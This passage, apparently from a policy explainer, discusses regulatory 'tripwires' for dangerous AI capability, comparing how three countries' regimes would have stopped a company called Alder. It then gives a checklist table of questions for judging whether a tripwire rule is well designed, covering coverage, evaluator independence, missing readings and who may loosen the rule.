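That result assumes hesitant officials. Bolder ones could have stopped Alder in month 4, before the specimen tripwire did. The result also depends on where the danger begins. If it begins at 220, the discretionary country has lost almost nothing, while the other two have stopped their leading companies for half a year or more.

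### A checklist for judging a tripwire

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Does the response address the danger? | The danger comes from internal use, but the rule only blocks public release |
| Which models does the indicator cover? | Only released models, or only those the company chooses to submit |
| Could two evaluators read the rule differently? | It leaves out the edition of the test, the success rate, or whether "a month" means working time |
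| When would it have fired on past data? | Nobody has checked, or it would have fired on every model since 2024 |
| How far below the danger is the threshold? | The threshold is the danger level itself, or the margin assumes last year's growth |
| What happens if a reading is missing, unclear or contradicted by another? | Work continues until somebody proves that the model is dangerous |
| Who takes the reading, and who pays them? | The company can choose, dismiss or censor the evaluator |
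| What happens if nobody makes a decision? | Nothing, because several agencies must first agree to act |
| What ends the response? | A date alone, or a promise to resume "when it is safe" |
| Who can loosen the rule, and on what grounds? | The company can, at once, because it believes a rival is less careful |
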